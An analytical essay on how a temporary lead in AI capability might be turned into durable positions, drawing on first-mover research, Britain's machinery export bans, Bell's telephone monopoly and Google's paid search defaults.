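# How a temporary AI lead could be turned into positions that outlast it

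## When an advantage survives the lead that created it

A technical lead is a period in which one company, government or research group has a capability that its rivals lack. Most leads end in technical parity, the point at which competitors' technology is as good as the leader's because they have copied it, hired away the people who built it, or reached the same result by another route. Some leaders keep something they acquired during the lead, such as a network of customers, a technical standard, an operating licence or a seat with a veto. A position is an asset, right, office or relationship that keeps its value to the holder after technical parity, and conversion is the use of a lead to obtain one.

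The companies that develop the most capable AI models also use some that they have not released, which gives them a private lead over everyone else. A lead of a few months may matter little if it fades unused, but a great deal if someone uses it to gain a position that lasts after others catch up.

A lead has become a position if the holder would still have an advantage after its rivals' technology caught up. A firm that makes the fastest computer on the market would lose its advantage once rivals matched its speed, unless its customers had spent years writing programs that run only on its machines. It would then keep those customers at least until rewriting the programs looked cheaper than staying.

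### What parity does to a first mover

Business scholars have for decades studied a narrower form of the problem, first-mover advantage, which is the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) groups its possible causes into three categories. A pioneer may lead in technology through patents, research or the experience of producing more than anyone else. It may acquire scarce assets before its rivals do. Or its customers may face switching costs, meaning the money, time or risk involved in moving to a rival. Montgomery and Lieberman later added a fourth cause, network effects, which occur when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

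Technological leadership is the lead itself, so by definition it ends when rivals reach parity. Patents are a partial exception, because a patent holder can stop a rival that already knows how to make the product. But patents expire, and they often fail to keep imitators out even before that. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Know-how gained through production also spreads, which is why latecomers managed to enter 39 chemical processing industries even though costs fell steeply with accumulated production.

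A company that uses its lead to acquire scarce assets can keep them after rivals catch up technologically, just as an oil company keeps its oilfield when a rival builds an equally good drill. But it is hard to know early on which assets will matter, and pioneers often guess wrong. According to Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage*, this kind of preemption "seldom confers a large advantage in practice".

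Switching costs also outlast the lead that created them. If moving costs a customer $1,000, a rival with an identical product has to be more than $1,000 cheaper before the customer gains anything by leaving. Network effects go further because they make the rival's product itself worse. A rival with the same technology but a tenth of the users has a less useful product, unless the two networks interconnect so that users of one can reach users of the other. The classic case is the Bell telephone company, which refused to interconnect with its rivals.

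*First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) points to one reason these last two advantages persist, which is that their value lies outside the pioneering firm, in the habits and commitments of its customers. A competitor can reverse-engineer a machine or recruit the people who designed it, but it can't copy several million customers who have already arranged their affairs around another firm's product.

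The evidence that network effects protect pioneers is more mixed than the theory suggests. Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 chapter describes a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which network effects on average shortened the pioneer's survival, though they lengthened it for larger pioneers and for more radical and technologically intense products. In a later study, pioneers gained most from strong network effects when their product was compatible with the previous generation's but not with their direct competitors'. Strong network effects hurt pioneers whose product was compatible with direct competitors' products but not with the previous generation's. Being first into a market with network effects is therefore risky, because customers may join another network.

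A leader's position can also survive rivals matching its technology and still fall to a new technology that makes the whole market start again, which is the greater threat. In *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016) followed 65 mobile phone companies in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, a period that included the change from second-generation to third-generation networks. The change eroded the first movers' market share and profitability. Fast market growth also reduced their share. This fits the logic of switching costs, which hold existing customers, because much of the business in a growing market comes from people who don't yet have a provider.

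All four causes are commercial, but some of the most durable positions are institutional. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry-timing strategies*, remark that researchers had overlooked how institutions affect the rewards of entering early. An operating licence or a blocking vote keeps its value after rivals catch up because the rule that created it usually doesn't depend on who has the better technology. A licence may last even longer under regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

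### How often first movers fail

In the 1980s most researchers thought that pioneers kept their advantage. Their main source was a database called PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), in which pioneers had an average market share of 29% and made up 70% of market leaders. But PIMS identified pioneers in a flawed way. It covered only businesses that still existed, and it relied on one informant in each to classify the business. Informants could choose "one of the pioneers", and about 52% did, including several from competing businesses in the same market.

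Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to include the defunct firms that had been left out. They took 50 product categories with about 500 brands and searched 450 articles and 125 books for the first firm to sell in each category. Wherever they could, they relied on accounts from the time when the market was forming, because early leaders can later be forgotten. In their example, a financial magazine of the 1960s described Howard Johnson's as the world's biggest highway restaurant chain and a pioneer of franchising, a description that most people today would guess referred to McDonald's.

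Golder and Tellis could not identify a pioneer in 14 of the categories because the market was too old. Of the pioneers in the other 36, 17 (47%) had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had stopped. The average pioneer had 10% of its market, and only four of the 36 still led theirs. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years. Failure was far more common in durable goods (67%) than in non-durables (28%), a difference that Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change.

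How much of this comes from counting the dead? When they left the failed firms out, the average share rose to 19%. That accounts for about half of the distance between their 10% and the roughly 30% of earlier studies, and they think that the rest is probably due to misidentified pioneers. Nor did they pick categories that were hard on first movers. One of their samples consisted of seven markets with a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox in copiers, and even there two of the seven true pioneers had failed. (Xerox was not among the true pioneers: 3M had sold a copier nine years earlier.)

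The firms that did well were mostly what Golder and Tellis call early leaders, the companies with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly. On average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the post-war categories. Only 8% failed, and 53% still led their markets. In mainframe computers, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, IBM entered in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated. Golder and Tellis suggest that early leaders won because they saw the opportunity and put large resources into building a mass market. If they are right, firms built their lasting advantage with money and organisation, and having the technology first was neither necessary nor much help.

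Lieberman and Montgomery were not entirely persuaded, objecting in their 1998 reassessment that the result depends on how broadly one defines a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying, but one could equally say that 3M pioneered copying on coated paper and Xerox pioneered copying on plain paper, which would make Xerox a very successful first mover. There is no neutral way to choose between these definitions. The same ambiguity will arise with AI, where people will disagree about whether a capability is new or a slight improvement on an old one.

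The choice of method matters just as much. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, compared 90 statistical tests from 22 studies. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, a test had a 99% chance of showing an advantage if it used all four research practices suspected of causing bias, and an 8% chance if it used none. One of the four was measuring success by market share instead of profit or survival. Another was leaving out failed firms, though VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that this biased the results, which is hard to reconcile with Golder and Tellis. Failed firms have no market share, and including them had a clear effect in Golder and Tellis's sample.

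In their last joint review of the field, in 2013, Lieberman and Montgomery concluded that first-mover advantages "often exist even though they are by no means inevitable" (quoted in Gomez and colleagues). Lieberman has since become more pessimistic. He said in an interview for UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) that first movers on balance do not do well, and that the problem of accounting for those that failed remains unsolved.

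Pioneers in the PIMS data earned higher profits than followers for about 12 to 14 years, and lower profits after that. Leaders have also had less and less time to turn a lead into a lasting position. Across 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

The 47% figure is a sensible starting point for anyone who expects an early product to become a lasting business, but a poor guide to licences, vetoes and official standards, which nobody has counted in the same way.

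### Prolonging a lead and converting it

A leader can also try to stop rivals from catching up. Britain tried to do this with its industrial technology for more than a century. In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and penalized anyone who enticed them away. According to a book extract published by Grove Atlantic, the worry at that time was losing iron founders and watchmakers. After the great textile inventions, Parliament restricted the export of machines as well. According to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, nobody could ship abroad any machine, engine, tool or implement for making cotton, steel or iron goods, or any part, model or plan of one.

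Britain's restrictions on the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery did not work well. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) draws on the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, and finds that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce between 1780 and 1843, despite officials' ingenuity. By February 1825 artisans were free to leave, but many machines still could not be exported. That month, according to Hansard, one member of Parliament saw no reason to keep the machines at home when the men could do the same work abroad. In June, Hansard records, another told the Commons that smugglers were already exporting all kinds of machinery on a large scale. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could get insurance.

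If foreign mills had obtained equally good machines overnight, the bans would have left Britain with no advantage, because their only value was in delaying that event. They prolonged Britain's lead, by an amount that is hard to estimate, but did not turn any of it into a position that would outlast it.

People at the time could see an alternative. In an 1826 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member described machine makers who could not fill orders worth £20,000 while workmen nearby were starving for lack of employment. The member, who was arguing for repeal of the law, said that England might then supply the whole world with machinery. Repeal would have been an attempt at conversion, in which Britain let foreign manufacturers catch up sooner in making cloth in exchange for a machine-building industry with customers abroad. Those customers might not have stayed once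 their own countries built good machines. By 1843 Parliament had lifted the last of the bans.

Prolonging a lead can be useful. The first-mover studies fairly consistently show that a pioneer's market-share advantage is larger when competitors take longer to enter, and a leader who is building a position has good reason to buy time. The British bans gave cotton masters time to keep selling cotton goods.

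### Who holds the position

Some of the people in Britain who shared in the lead did not want the bans on exporting machinery. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage gives the official reason for the ban, a fear that foreigners would use improved British machines to compete with British manufacturers, and then says it sacrificed the interests of the machine makers. The state, the cotton firms and the machine makers each had a lead in a different sense, and the ban that protected the cotton firms cost the machine makers money.

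It matters who holds the advantage, and with AI the holder could be a state, a company or an insider group. A state can write laws and sign treaties, and its positions normally outlast the officials who obtained them. A company can own networks, contracts and licences, but its profits belong to its shareholders, and whoever controls its board makes the decisions. An insider group is a few people inside an AI developer who control its most capable models or have first use of them.

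A company can hold a lasting position without the people behind it holding one, and the reverse is also possible, though people tend to treat the two as the same. Suppose that a developer used its lead to build a network that no competitor could dislodge. The company would have a position, but the handful of people who had run the models would have one only to the extent that they held shares, or offices from which nobody could remove them. Conversely, Lieberman and Montgomery note that many start-ups enter a market early in the hope that a larger firm will buy them. If the buyer then retires the brand, the pioneer counts as a failure under Golder and Tellis's definition, even though the founders may have got what they wanted.

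Cases from different centuries are easier to compare when the same facts are on the table for each. Five matter most here:

1. how long the lead lasted;
2. how long the holder took to build the position;
3. whose consent the holder needed;
4. how long the position lasted;
5. what ended it.

The first two entries together show whether a shorter lead would have been enough. The third shows whether speed would have helped at all, since better technology does not make a legislature vote sooner or a foreign government sign. Britain's lead in textile machinery lasted for decades, but its bans produced no position, so the second and fourth entries are blank. Parliament's consent was easy to get, but the policy also needed the cooperation of artisans, machine makers and shippers, and too many of them had better offers.

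## The Bell telephone company after its patents expired

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and American Bell, the company that came to own the patent, fought off nearly all competition until its basic patents expired in 1893–94. Thousands of independent telephone companies then entered the business, and by 1907 they had almost as many telephones as Bell. But Bell recovered, and by the end of the 1930s it owned more than four-fifths of the telephones in the United States. Its long-distance subsidiary, AT&T, had by then become the parent of the whole group, called the Bell System, which the government broke up in 1984.

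Better telephones cannot explain the recovery, because the leading independent makers had matched Bell's quality several years before it began.

### What Bell built while it had its patents

Bell's lead was more legal than technical. The telephone was a fairly simple and inexpensive device, and Milton Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) describes rival companies springing up throughout the 1880s despite the patents. In 1884 one of them opened an exchange (the office where operators connect subscribers' lines) in Utica, New York, and soon had 300 subscribers at less than half of Bell's rates. When Bell's own exchange began to lose customers, Bell shut the rival down with an infringement suit. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, had already left the telephone business under an 1879 settlement. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent rights in 1888 by a single vote, as the legal historian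 Christopher Beauchamp recounts in Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* (2026).

The patents were very profitable. Gabel, in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, puts the return on shareholders' investment at almost 46%. Bell could make a telephone for about $4 and leased it to its local companies for $14 a year.

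Those profits depended on the patents, but Bell also used the patents to impose terms on its local companies that would last longer. Theodore Vail, its general manager until 1887, gave each local company an exclusive territory but reserved for the parent company the right to connect exchanges with one another. A local company that broke away would lose its lines to the surrounding Bell towns. The local companies accepted these terms because nobody else could legally supply them with telephones, and the terms still bound them after 1894.

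Vail had modelled the system on the telegraph, as a service for businesses in the main cities. In 1894 Bell had about 240,000 telephones, or one for every 225 people, and at least 85% of them were in businesses. About half of the towns with between 2,500 and 10,000 people had no exchange.

### How the independents took half the market

The patent on Bell's telephone receiver expired on 30 January 1894. Roughly 6,000 independent companies started in the following years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Most of them started in towns that Bell had never wired, then expanded into the cities. By 1904, about 60% of American towns and cities with more than 5,000 people had two competing telephone systems.

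Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and its return on investment fell to about 8%. The number of Bell telephones still grew by more than 20% in an average year, but the independents grew faster.

| Year | Bell's share of US telephones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 100% | Gabel |
| 1902 | 56% | Gabel |
| 1907 | 51% | Gabel |
| 1912 | 59% | Gabel |
| 1921 | 64% | Broadband Breakfast |
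| 1939 | 83% | Broadband Breakfast |

These shares count only the telephones that Bell owned. Mueller also counts telephones of independents connected to Bell's lines, which raises Bell's 1907 share to 63%. At an event covered by Broadband Breakfast, the historian Claude Fischer dated the low point to 1910 and said Bell was back to 80 or 90% by the 1920s. That recovery is too early to fit the ownership figures, so Fischer may be counting differently.

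### What a larger network is worth

Suppose a town has 100 telephone subscribers, 60 on network A, 40 on network B, and nobody on both. The number of people a newcomer can reach depends on whether the two networks interconnect.

| The newcomer joins | Without interconnection | With interconnection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 people | 100 people |
| B | 40 people | 100 people |
| Both, paying twice | 100 people | 100 people |

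If the networks don't interconnect and a newcomer values each person they can call at 10 cents a month, A is worth $6 a month to them and B is worth $4. B then has to charge at least $2 less to attract the newcomer, even if its telephones are just as good. If the next ten newcomers all choose A, its lead grows to 30 people, and B has to charge at least $3 less to attract the next one. A network effect can therefore turn a modest lead in subscribers into a large one with no further improvement in technology.

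With interconnection, either network lets the newcomer reach 100 people, so A's larger subscriber base no longer gives it a $2 advantage and the newcomer chooses on price and service. Existing subscribers on both networks gain, but B's gain more, since each can now reach 60 more people, compared with 40 more for each of A's. A's owner therefore has good reason to refuse interconnection unless the law requires it.

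J. W. Gleed of Bell's Missouri and Kansas company made the same argument in 1907, when the Missouri legislature was considering such a law. He imagined a competitor with 1,001 subscribers facing a Bell exchange whose subscribers could each reach 6,000 people. The law would let each of the competitor's customers reach 7,000 people instead of 1,000, "without a penny of expense" to the competitor. Bell's lawyers called compulsory connection a seizure of property. They could cite Supreme Court rulings that a railway or telegraph company had to serve the public without discrimination but did not owe the same duty to its competitors.

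Most of the organised independents did not want to connect with Bell either. In 1896 an independent company in Norwalk, Ohio, prepared to sue Bell for a connection, and the other independents in the state begged it to withdraw. They had the larger network in much of rural Ohio, with exchanges in 75 small towns, while Bell had 31 exchanges in Ohio towns with fewer than 10,000 people. They feared that if Norwalk won, Bell could demand access to their lines as well.

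The example also treats everyone as equally worth calling, but subscribers valued some connections more than others, and this helped the smaller network. A farmer might care more about reaching the nearest market town than reaching all of Boston. Businesses could also belong to both networks. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 1910, 18% of subscribers had two telephones, and the rate was 86% among banks but only 9% among households. A family with one telephone could therefore reach many of the businesses it needed on either network, and had less reason to join the larger one.

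### How Bell recovered

Refusing all connections did Bell more harm than good at first. Mueller points out that the independents grew fastest between 1894 and 1902, when Bell refused to connect even with companies that did not compete with it. When an independent opened an exchange in a town without Bell service, Bell's customers could not call it.

In 1901 Bell began to connect with some independents. An independent could join Bell's network if it did not compete with a Bell exchange, used telephones made by Bell's manufacturing company, Western Electric, and connected only to Bell's long-distance lines. In the example, if a neighbouring town with 30 subscribers connected to A alone, a newcomer could reach 90 people through A but still only 40 through B.

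By 1907 Bell's local company for most of Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Iowa had 310 exchanges of its own and connections to 777 owned by independent companies. In some places Bell gave up its own exchange to get an independent to agree to connect. In Emporia, Kansas, for example, Bell had 131 subscribers and the independent had 1,200. Bell closed its exchange and connected to the independent's, which gave the rest of its network access to almost every telephone subscriber in town.

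Bell also built lines and exchanges quickly, opening about 3,500 exchanges in towns with fewer than 10,000 people between 1894 and 1907. Some lost money, but each made Bell's service more useful to people elsewhere. The independents had trouble matching this because their lines belonged to many small companies with different operating codes, charges and time limits. Their share of calls between towns fell from 37% in 1902 to 24% in 1907.

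#### Did better long-distance technology do it?

Bell had a technical advantage over long distances. Gabel credits loading coils, which reduce how much a signal weakens along a wire, with making a long-distance telephone system possible for the first time. Vacuum-tube amplifiers later extended the range across the continent. Both came from outside inventors, but Bell had the money and the lines to use them.

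Few people made such calls, however. At most 5% of calls went further than 50 miles, and the independents could build lines of up to 100 miles without any Bell patent. Mueller (1989) concluded in *The Telephone War* that Bell's ability to connect its subscribers with almost everyone within 100 miles decided the contest. Amplifiers also came too late to have started Bell's recovery. Its share of telephones had been rising since 1907, and it reached its goal of transcontinental calls in 1915.

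Several cities provide a rough test of how much long-distance service mattered in the competition for subscribers. The independent company in Los Angeles kept about half of the city's subscribers for years, although it had no lines out of the state and, for most of its existence, none to San Francisco. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, the independent's lead had become overwhelming by 1913, although Bell offered better long-distance service. People could use Bell's long-distance service without subscribing to Bell. In Middletown, New York, where the independent had 400 subscribers and Bell had 89, an AT&T inspector in 1901 found six people waiting at the Bell office for long-distance calls, in a dark space less than six feet square.

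Even around New York City, where the evidence for the importance of Bell's technology is strongest, the network effect explains more. No independent managed to open in the city, and those within 50 to 100 miles of it struggled. They could have built lines of that length with ordinary equipment, but they had no access to the city's subscribers, all of whom were Bell customers. Bell's technical edge probably mattered most to a small number of businesses that often called distant cities.

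#### Money and purchases

Bell's assets rose from $120 million in 1895 to $453 million in 1905, and it had to raise much of the money from outside investors. In 1907 a group of bankers around J. P. Morgan and George Baker took control and brought Vail back as president.

The independents had a harder time raising capital. Their 1899 attempt to set up a national long-distance network collapsed after Morgan asked its main backer, Peter Widener, to withdraw. Gabel says bankers were also reluctant to finance exchanges with no connection to the outside world, so the independents' smaller networks made it harder to borrow money for expansion. Many had also promised cities low rates without setting aside enough to replace their equipment. By 1906, companies in St. Louis, Cleveland and several other cities were asking for rate increases of 20 to 50%.

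Vail slowed construction and bought competitors instead. According to AT&T's yearly record, reproduced in History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, Bell bought almost 136,000 telephones from other companies in 1912. Between 1912 and 1934, it bought about 1.7 million and sold about 440,000.

Even so, purchases account directly for only a small part of the recovery. From 1913 to 1921 Bell bought about 306,000 more telephones than it sold, while the number it owned grew by almost 4 million, mostly through new telephones. These figures leave out Vail's first years. They also don't capture the full effect of buying the only competitor in a city, which could affect far more people than the competitor's own subscribers.

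### Vail's bargain with the regulators

In AT&T's annual report for 1907, Vail introduced the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". He used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber should be able to call every other on a single, centrally managed network, which would require an end to competing exchanges. People later took the term to mean an affordable telephone in every home.

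Many business customers agreed. The Merchants Association of New York complained in 1905 that competition left a choice between "half service or a double price". Others worried that a monopoly would raise its rates, and Vail responded by accepting public regulation. In return, he wanted protection from competitors that served only the profitable parts of a territory.

*The Competitive Years*, a history of telephone regulation, explains why Bell preferred to deal with states rather than cities. New York and Chicago produced 30 to 35% of its earnings, so low rates there would have left much less money for rural service. A state commission could spread costs over a larger area. An adviser hired by the company also thought that volunteering for regulation would bring easier terms than resisting until it was imposed.

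In 1910, Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, authority over interstate telephone service. The ICC considered telephone rates in only four cases over the next 24 years. Between 1910 and 1920, 31 states set up their own telephone regulation. Their commissions generally favoured a single connected network under one company, usually Bell, and moved local rates towards Bell's higher prices. Many also discouraged the cheap shared lines that independent companies had used to attract customers.

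Bell could now keep a territory partly because regulators did not want a second company there. Many independent telephone companies supported regulation because it protected their territories too. American airlines later benefited in a similar way from a regulator that admitted no rivals.

### The Kingsbury Commitment and the Willis-Graham Act

The independents complained to the Justice Department about Bell's purchases. Postal Telegraph also objected, because AT&T had bought about 30% of Western Union, Postal Telegraph's main competitor, in 1909. Facing an antitrust suit and possibly a government takeover, AT&T settled. In a letter of 19 December 1913, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised the attorney general that the company would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies if the ICC objected, and let independent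 exchanges connect to its long-distance lines.

The promises left most of Bell's position intact. Bell could still buy independents that did not compete with it, and the right to connect was narrow. According to Broadband Breakfast, the right applied only to exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and each call cost an extra ten cents and had to travel entirely over Bell's wires. Independents' customers could call Bell customers but could not receive calls from them. The right would not have helped in the town with 100 subscribers, where somebody on network B still could not have called a neighbour on network A. The terms of connection matter as much as the duty to connect, and the same will be true of the protocols that link AI systems to other companies' software.

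The limit on purchases soon weakened as well. In 1914 the attorney general's office allowed Bell to buy an independent in a town with two systems. In 1917 the Justice Department agreed to let Bell buy competing exchanges if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. Bell and the independents could then exchange customers until each had some towns to itself. The federal government ran the whole telephone system for a year from August 1918 and also favoured consolidation.

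In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies merge with the ICC's approval. Many independents had asked for it. They were short of money, and Bell was often the only likely buyer. The ICC approved 271 of the 274 purchases it reviewed between 1921 and 1934. When the independents became alarmed at how quickly Bell was buying, AT&T promised in 1922 to make no more purchases unless the public's convenience or "special reasons" required them. Gabel notes that these exceptions allowed AT&T to buy whatever it wanted.

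### Three explanations of the monopoly

The traditional explanation, that the telephone was a natural monopoly which one company could serve more cheaply than two, fits long-distance lines better than local exchanges. Two companies did duplicate some wires and poles, but a larger exchange often cost more to run per customer. Its switchboard had to be able to connect every pair of subscribers, and the number of pairs rose much faster than the number of subscribers. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 1,000 has 499,500. In the early 1880s a Bell manager expected to have to raise rates by $5 for every 100 new subscribers.

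Mueller argues that the saving instead went to users, who needed only one telephone to reach everybody. In Mueller's example, two networks each charge $5 a month, and after they merge, the larger exchange has to charge $6. Somebody who had paid for both saves $4 a month, while everyone else pays $1 more.

At those prices, 2,923 subscribers in Louisville would have saved $4 a month each, and the other 13,340 would have paid an extra dollar. The city's total bill would have gone up by about $1,600 a month. The merger would still have been worthwhile if most people who subscribed to only one network were willing to pay a dollar to reach the other, but a household that called only friends and local shops might not have been. This helps explain why businesses led the campaign for one system.

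Gabel puts more weight on politics, arguing that Bell escaped competition by buying its rivals and promoting regulation that protected it, when lawmakers could instead have required the networks to connect. Fischer gives a harsher account, in which Bell sued its competitors' customers and bribed local officials. Gabel also argues that Bell used its refusal to connect to hold the independents back, whereas Mueller thinks the refusal encouraged both sides to build their networks.

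The timing supports Mueller for the years before 1907, when the independents grew to half of the market without connections to Bell's network, and Gabel for the years after. Network effects had produced a near draw, with two systems side by side in more than half of the larger towns for about a decade. Bell's later gains relied on selective connection and better access to money, and the last competing exchanges disappeared only after regulators and Congress had decided that one system was preferable to two. Mueller and Gabel agree that this decision was important, and disagree mainly about whether Bell engineered it or telephone users wanted it.

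### The break-up of 1984

The patents had given Bell an effective monopoly for 14 years. After they expired, it took Bell another 27 years, until the Willis-Graham Act, to secure a second monopoly, which required the consent of state legislatures, federal officials and many of the independents. The second monopoly lasted about 63 years.

A new technology, microwave radio, helped end AT&T's long-distance monopoly because it could carry calls between cities without a continuous wire. In 1969 federal regulators let a small company, later known as MCI, build a microwave link over AT&T's objections. But a long-distance competitor still needed Bell's local exchanges to start and finish ordinary calls. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, arguing that the company used its control of those exchanges to hold back competition in long-distance service and equipment. AT&T settled in 1982, and on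 1 January 1984 it gave up its local companies, which had to offer its long-distance rivals the same connections as AT&T. The local companies kept their own monopolies for years afterwards.

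## Google Search and the purchase of default placement

Google first gained its hold on web search with a better product. For about two decades it has also paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers for default placement, so that browsers and phones send searches to Google unless the user changes a setting. These payments reached about $26 billion in 2021. The deals required only the consent of the companies Google paid, whereas Bell needed regulators and Congress to secure its second monopoly.

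### How the lead paid for the defaults

In June 2000 people could choose from many search engines. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, a 2001 study, covers the 19 largest and reports that none of them could search the whole web. Google, then two years old, often gave visibly better results. It ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were, while older engines relied mainly on the words on the page.

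Google agreed in 2002 to supply search for Apple's Safari browser, and in 2005 it began sharing the advertising revenue with Apple. It made similar deals with Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, and later with Samsung and the big American carriers. Google also bought Android, a phone operating system, and let phone makers use it for free. But phone makers who wanted Google's app store had to install Google's search and its Chrome browser.

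Google can pay for default placement with part of what it earns from ads beside its search results. Suppose it earns $50 from every 1,000 searches on a certain phone and pays the phone's maker 36% of that, or $18. (At the antitrust trial, one of Google's expert witnesses put Apple's share of the revenue from Safari at 36%.) A rival that earns only $30 per 1,000 searches would have to pay 60% of its revenue to match the $18. If a third of the phone's users then switched back to Google, the rival would earn only $20 and have to pay 90%.

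The extra searches also helped Google improve its results. When many people type the same words, skip the first link and click the third, a search engine can move the third link up. This data feedback works a little like a network effect, except that users help one another only indirectly, through what the company learns from their clicks. Better results bring in more searches and more advertisers, and the revenue pays for the next round of contracts.

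Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and about 89% in 2020, when its share on phones was almost 95%. The move from desktop computers to phones was the kind of change that had eroded the first movers' shares in European mobile networks. Google's share grew instead, helped by its ownership of Android and its contract with Apple.

### The ruling of August 2024

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google unlawfully monopolised two markets, general search and the text ads shown with search results. Google did so through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

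American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, so the case depended on Google's contracts for default placement. Judge Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine in the country. But the contracts covered about half of all American searches, and most users kept the default even though they could change it. He found that the contracts denied rivals the searches they needed to improve.

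Google's spending suggests it thought defaults mattered a great deal. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion for them, nearly four times everything else it spent specifically on search. In 2022 it paid Apple alone about $20 billion. Google estimated in 2020 that if it lost the default on Apple's mobile devices, it would lose 60 to 80% of its searches there and between $28 billion and $33 billion in net revenue.

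### What keeps people on Google

People may use Google because it is better, because they never think about the setting, or because they wrongly believe the alternative is worse than it is. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate these causes with a field experiment. (Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google.)

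They recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% used Google at the start, and almost all the others used Microsoft's Bing. The economists randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

- a control group;
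- an active-choice group, which had to pick a default engine and received help in setting it;
- a default-change group, which could earn $10 by using Bing for two days and then heard nothing more about it;
- a bonus group, which could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks and then had to make an active choice.

Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect on Google users. Only 1.2% of those in the active-choice group switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google when they faced the same choice.

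Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect. In the main $10 group, 58% of Google users switched, and 33% of those who switched chose to stay with Bing after the payments stopped. Two months after the study began, Bing had 22% of searches in the whole bonus group, including people who had turned down the money, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. The only difference between the groups was that many people in the bonus group had used Bing for two weeks. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said they did so because it was better than they had expected, and 57% because they had got used to it.

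In the default-change group, where nobody had to choose a search engine at the end, Bing kept about 40% of searches. Of the participants still using it, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% had forgotten to switch back or thought it too much effort. Some of the 42% would probably have returned to Google if asked.

#### Habit, misjudged quality and data

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate the American desktop market under different conditions.

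| Scenario | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Present conditions | 88.9% |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Everyone knows this and makes an active choice | 75.8% |
| Browsers show a choice screen to Chrome users only | 87.6% |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% |

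In the model, changing the setting takes people almost no effort, but 34% of them never consider it. Most people who do consider it choose Google, so inattention alone does not explain Google's share. Misjudging the quality of search engines accounts for about nine percentage points of that share. Removing both inattention and misjudgment lowers it by 13 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, because a person who never thinks about search engines and also underrates Bing will stay with Google if only one of these is corrected.

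So Google's default on Chrome seems to work mainly by keeping people from ever trying anything else. Few of them want to switch but find it hard. This also explains why choice screens, which the European Union required for Android phones after its own case against Google, have had little effect.

The estimate of data's effect comes from Bing's logs. The economists followed 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's records for the previous year, and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. They counted only the improvement that came from changes in the top-ranked link, so that changes in who was searching would not be mistaken for better results. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly the same small amount. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches for a term would raise it by about 1.5 percentage points. With all of Google's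 data, Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, too little for most users to notice.

This result is some evidence against the idea that data feedback alone makes a leader unbeatable, but it is the weakest part of the study. It depends on strong assumptions and extends findings for new search terms to very common ones. Bing also already had a great deal of data, so if returns diminish in this way, a start-up with a hundredth of Bing's searches would gain considerably more from Google's data than Bing would.

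The rest of the study has limits too. The participants were paid online survey takers who were richer and better educated than the average American. They all searched on desktop computers, whereas the largest payment at issue in the trial also covered phones. The simulations start from the quality of both engines in 2024, so they can't show how good Bing would have become if it had won more of the defaults, and the money that came with them, 15 years earlier.

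### Had rivals caught up?

Google's defence was that people chose the better product, and most of the evidence indicates that its product was better. In the experiment, 61% of users rated Google a lot better than Bing before the trial period began, and the simulations suggest that about three-quarters of people would use Google even if they knew both engines well and had to choose.

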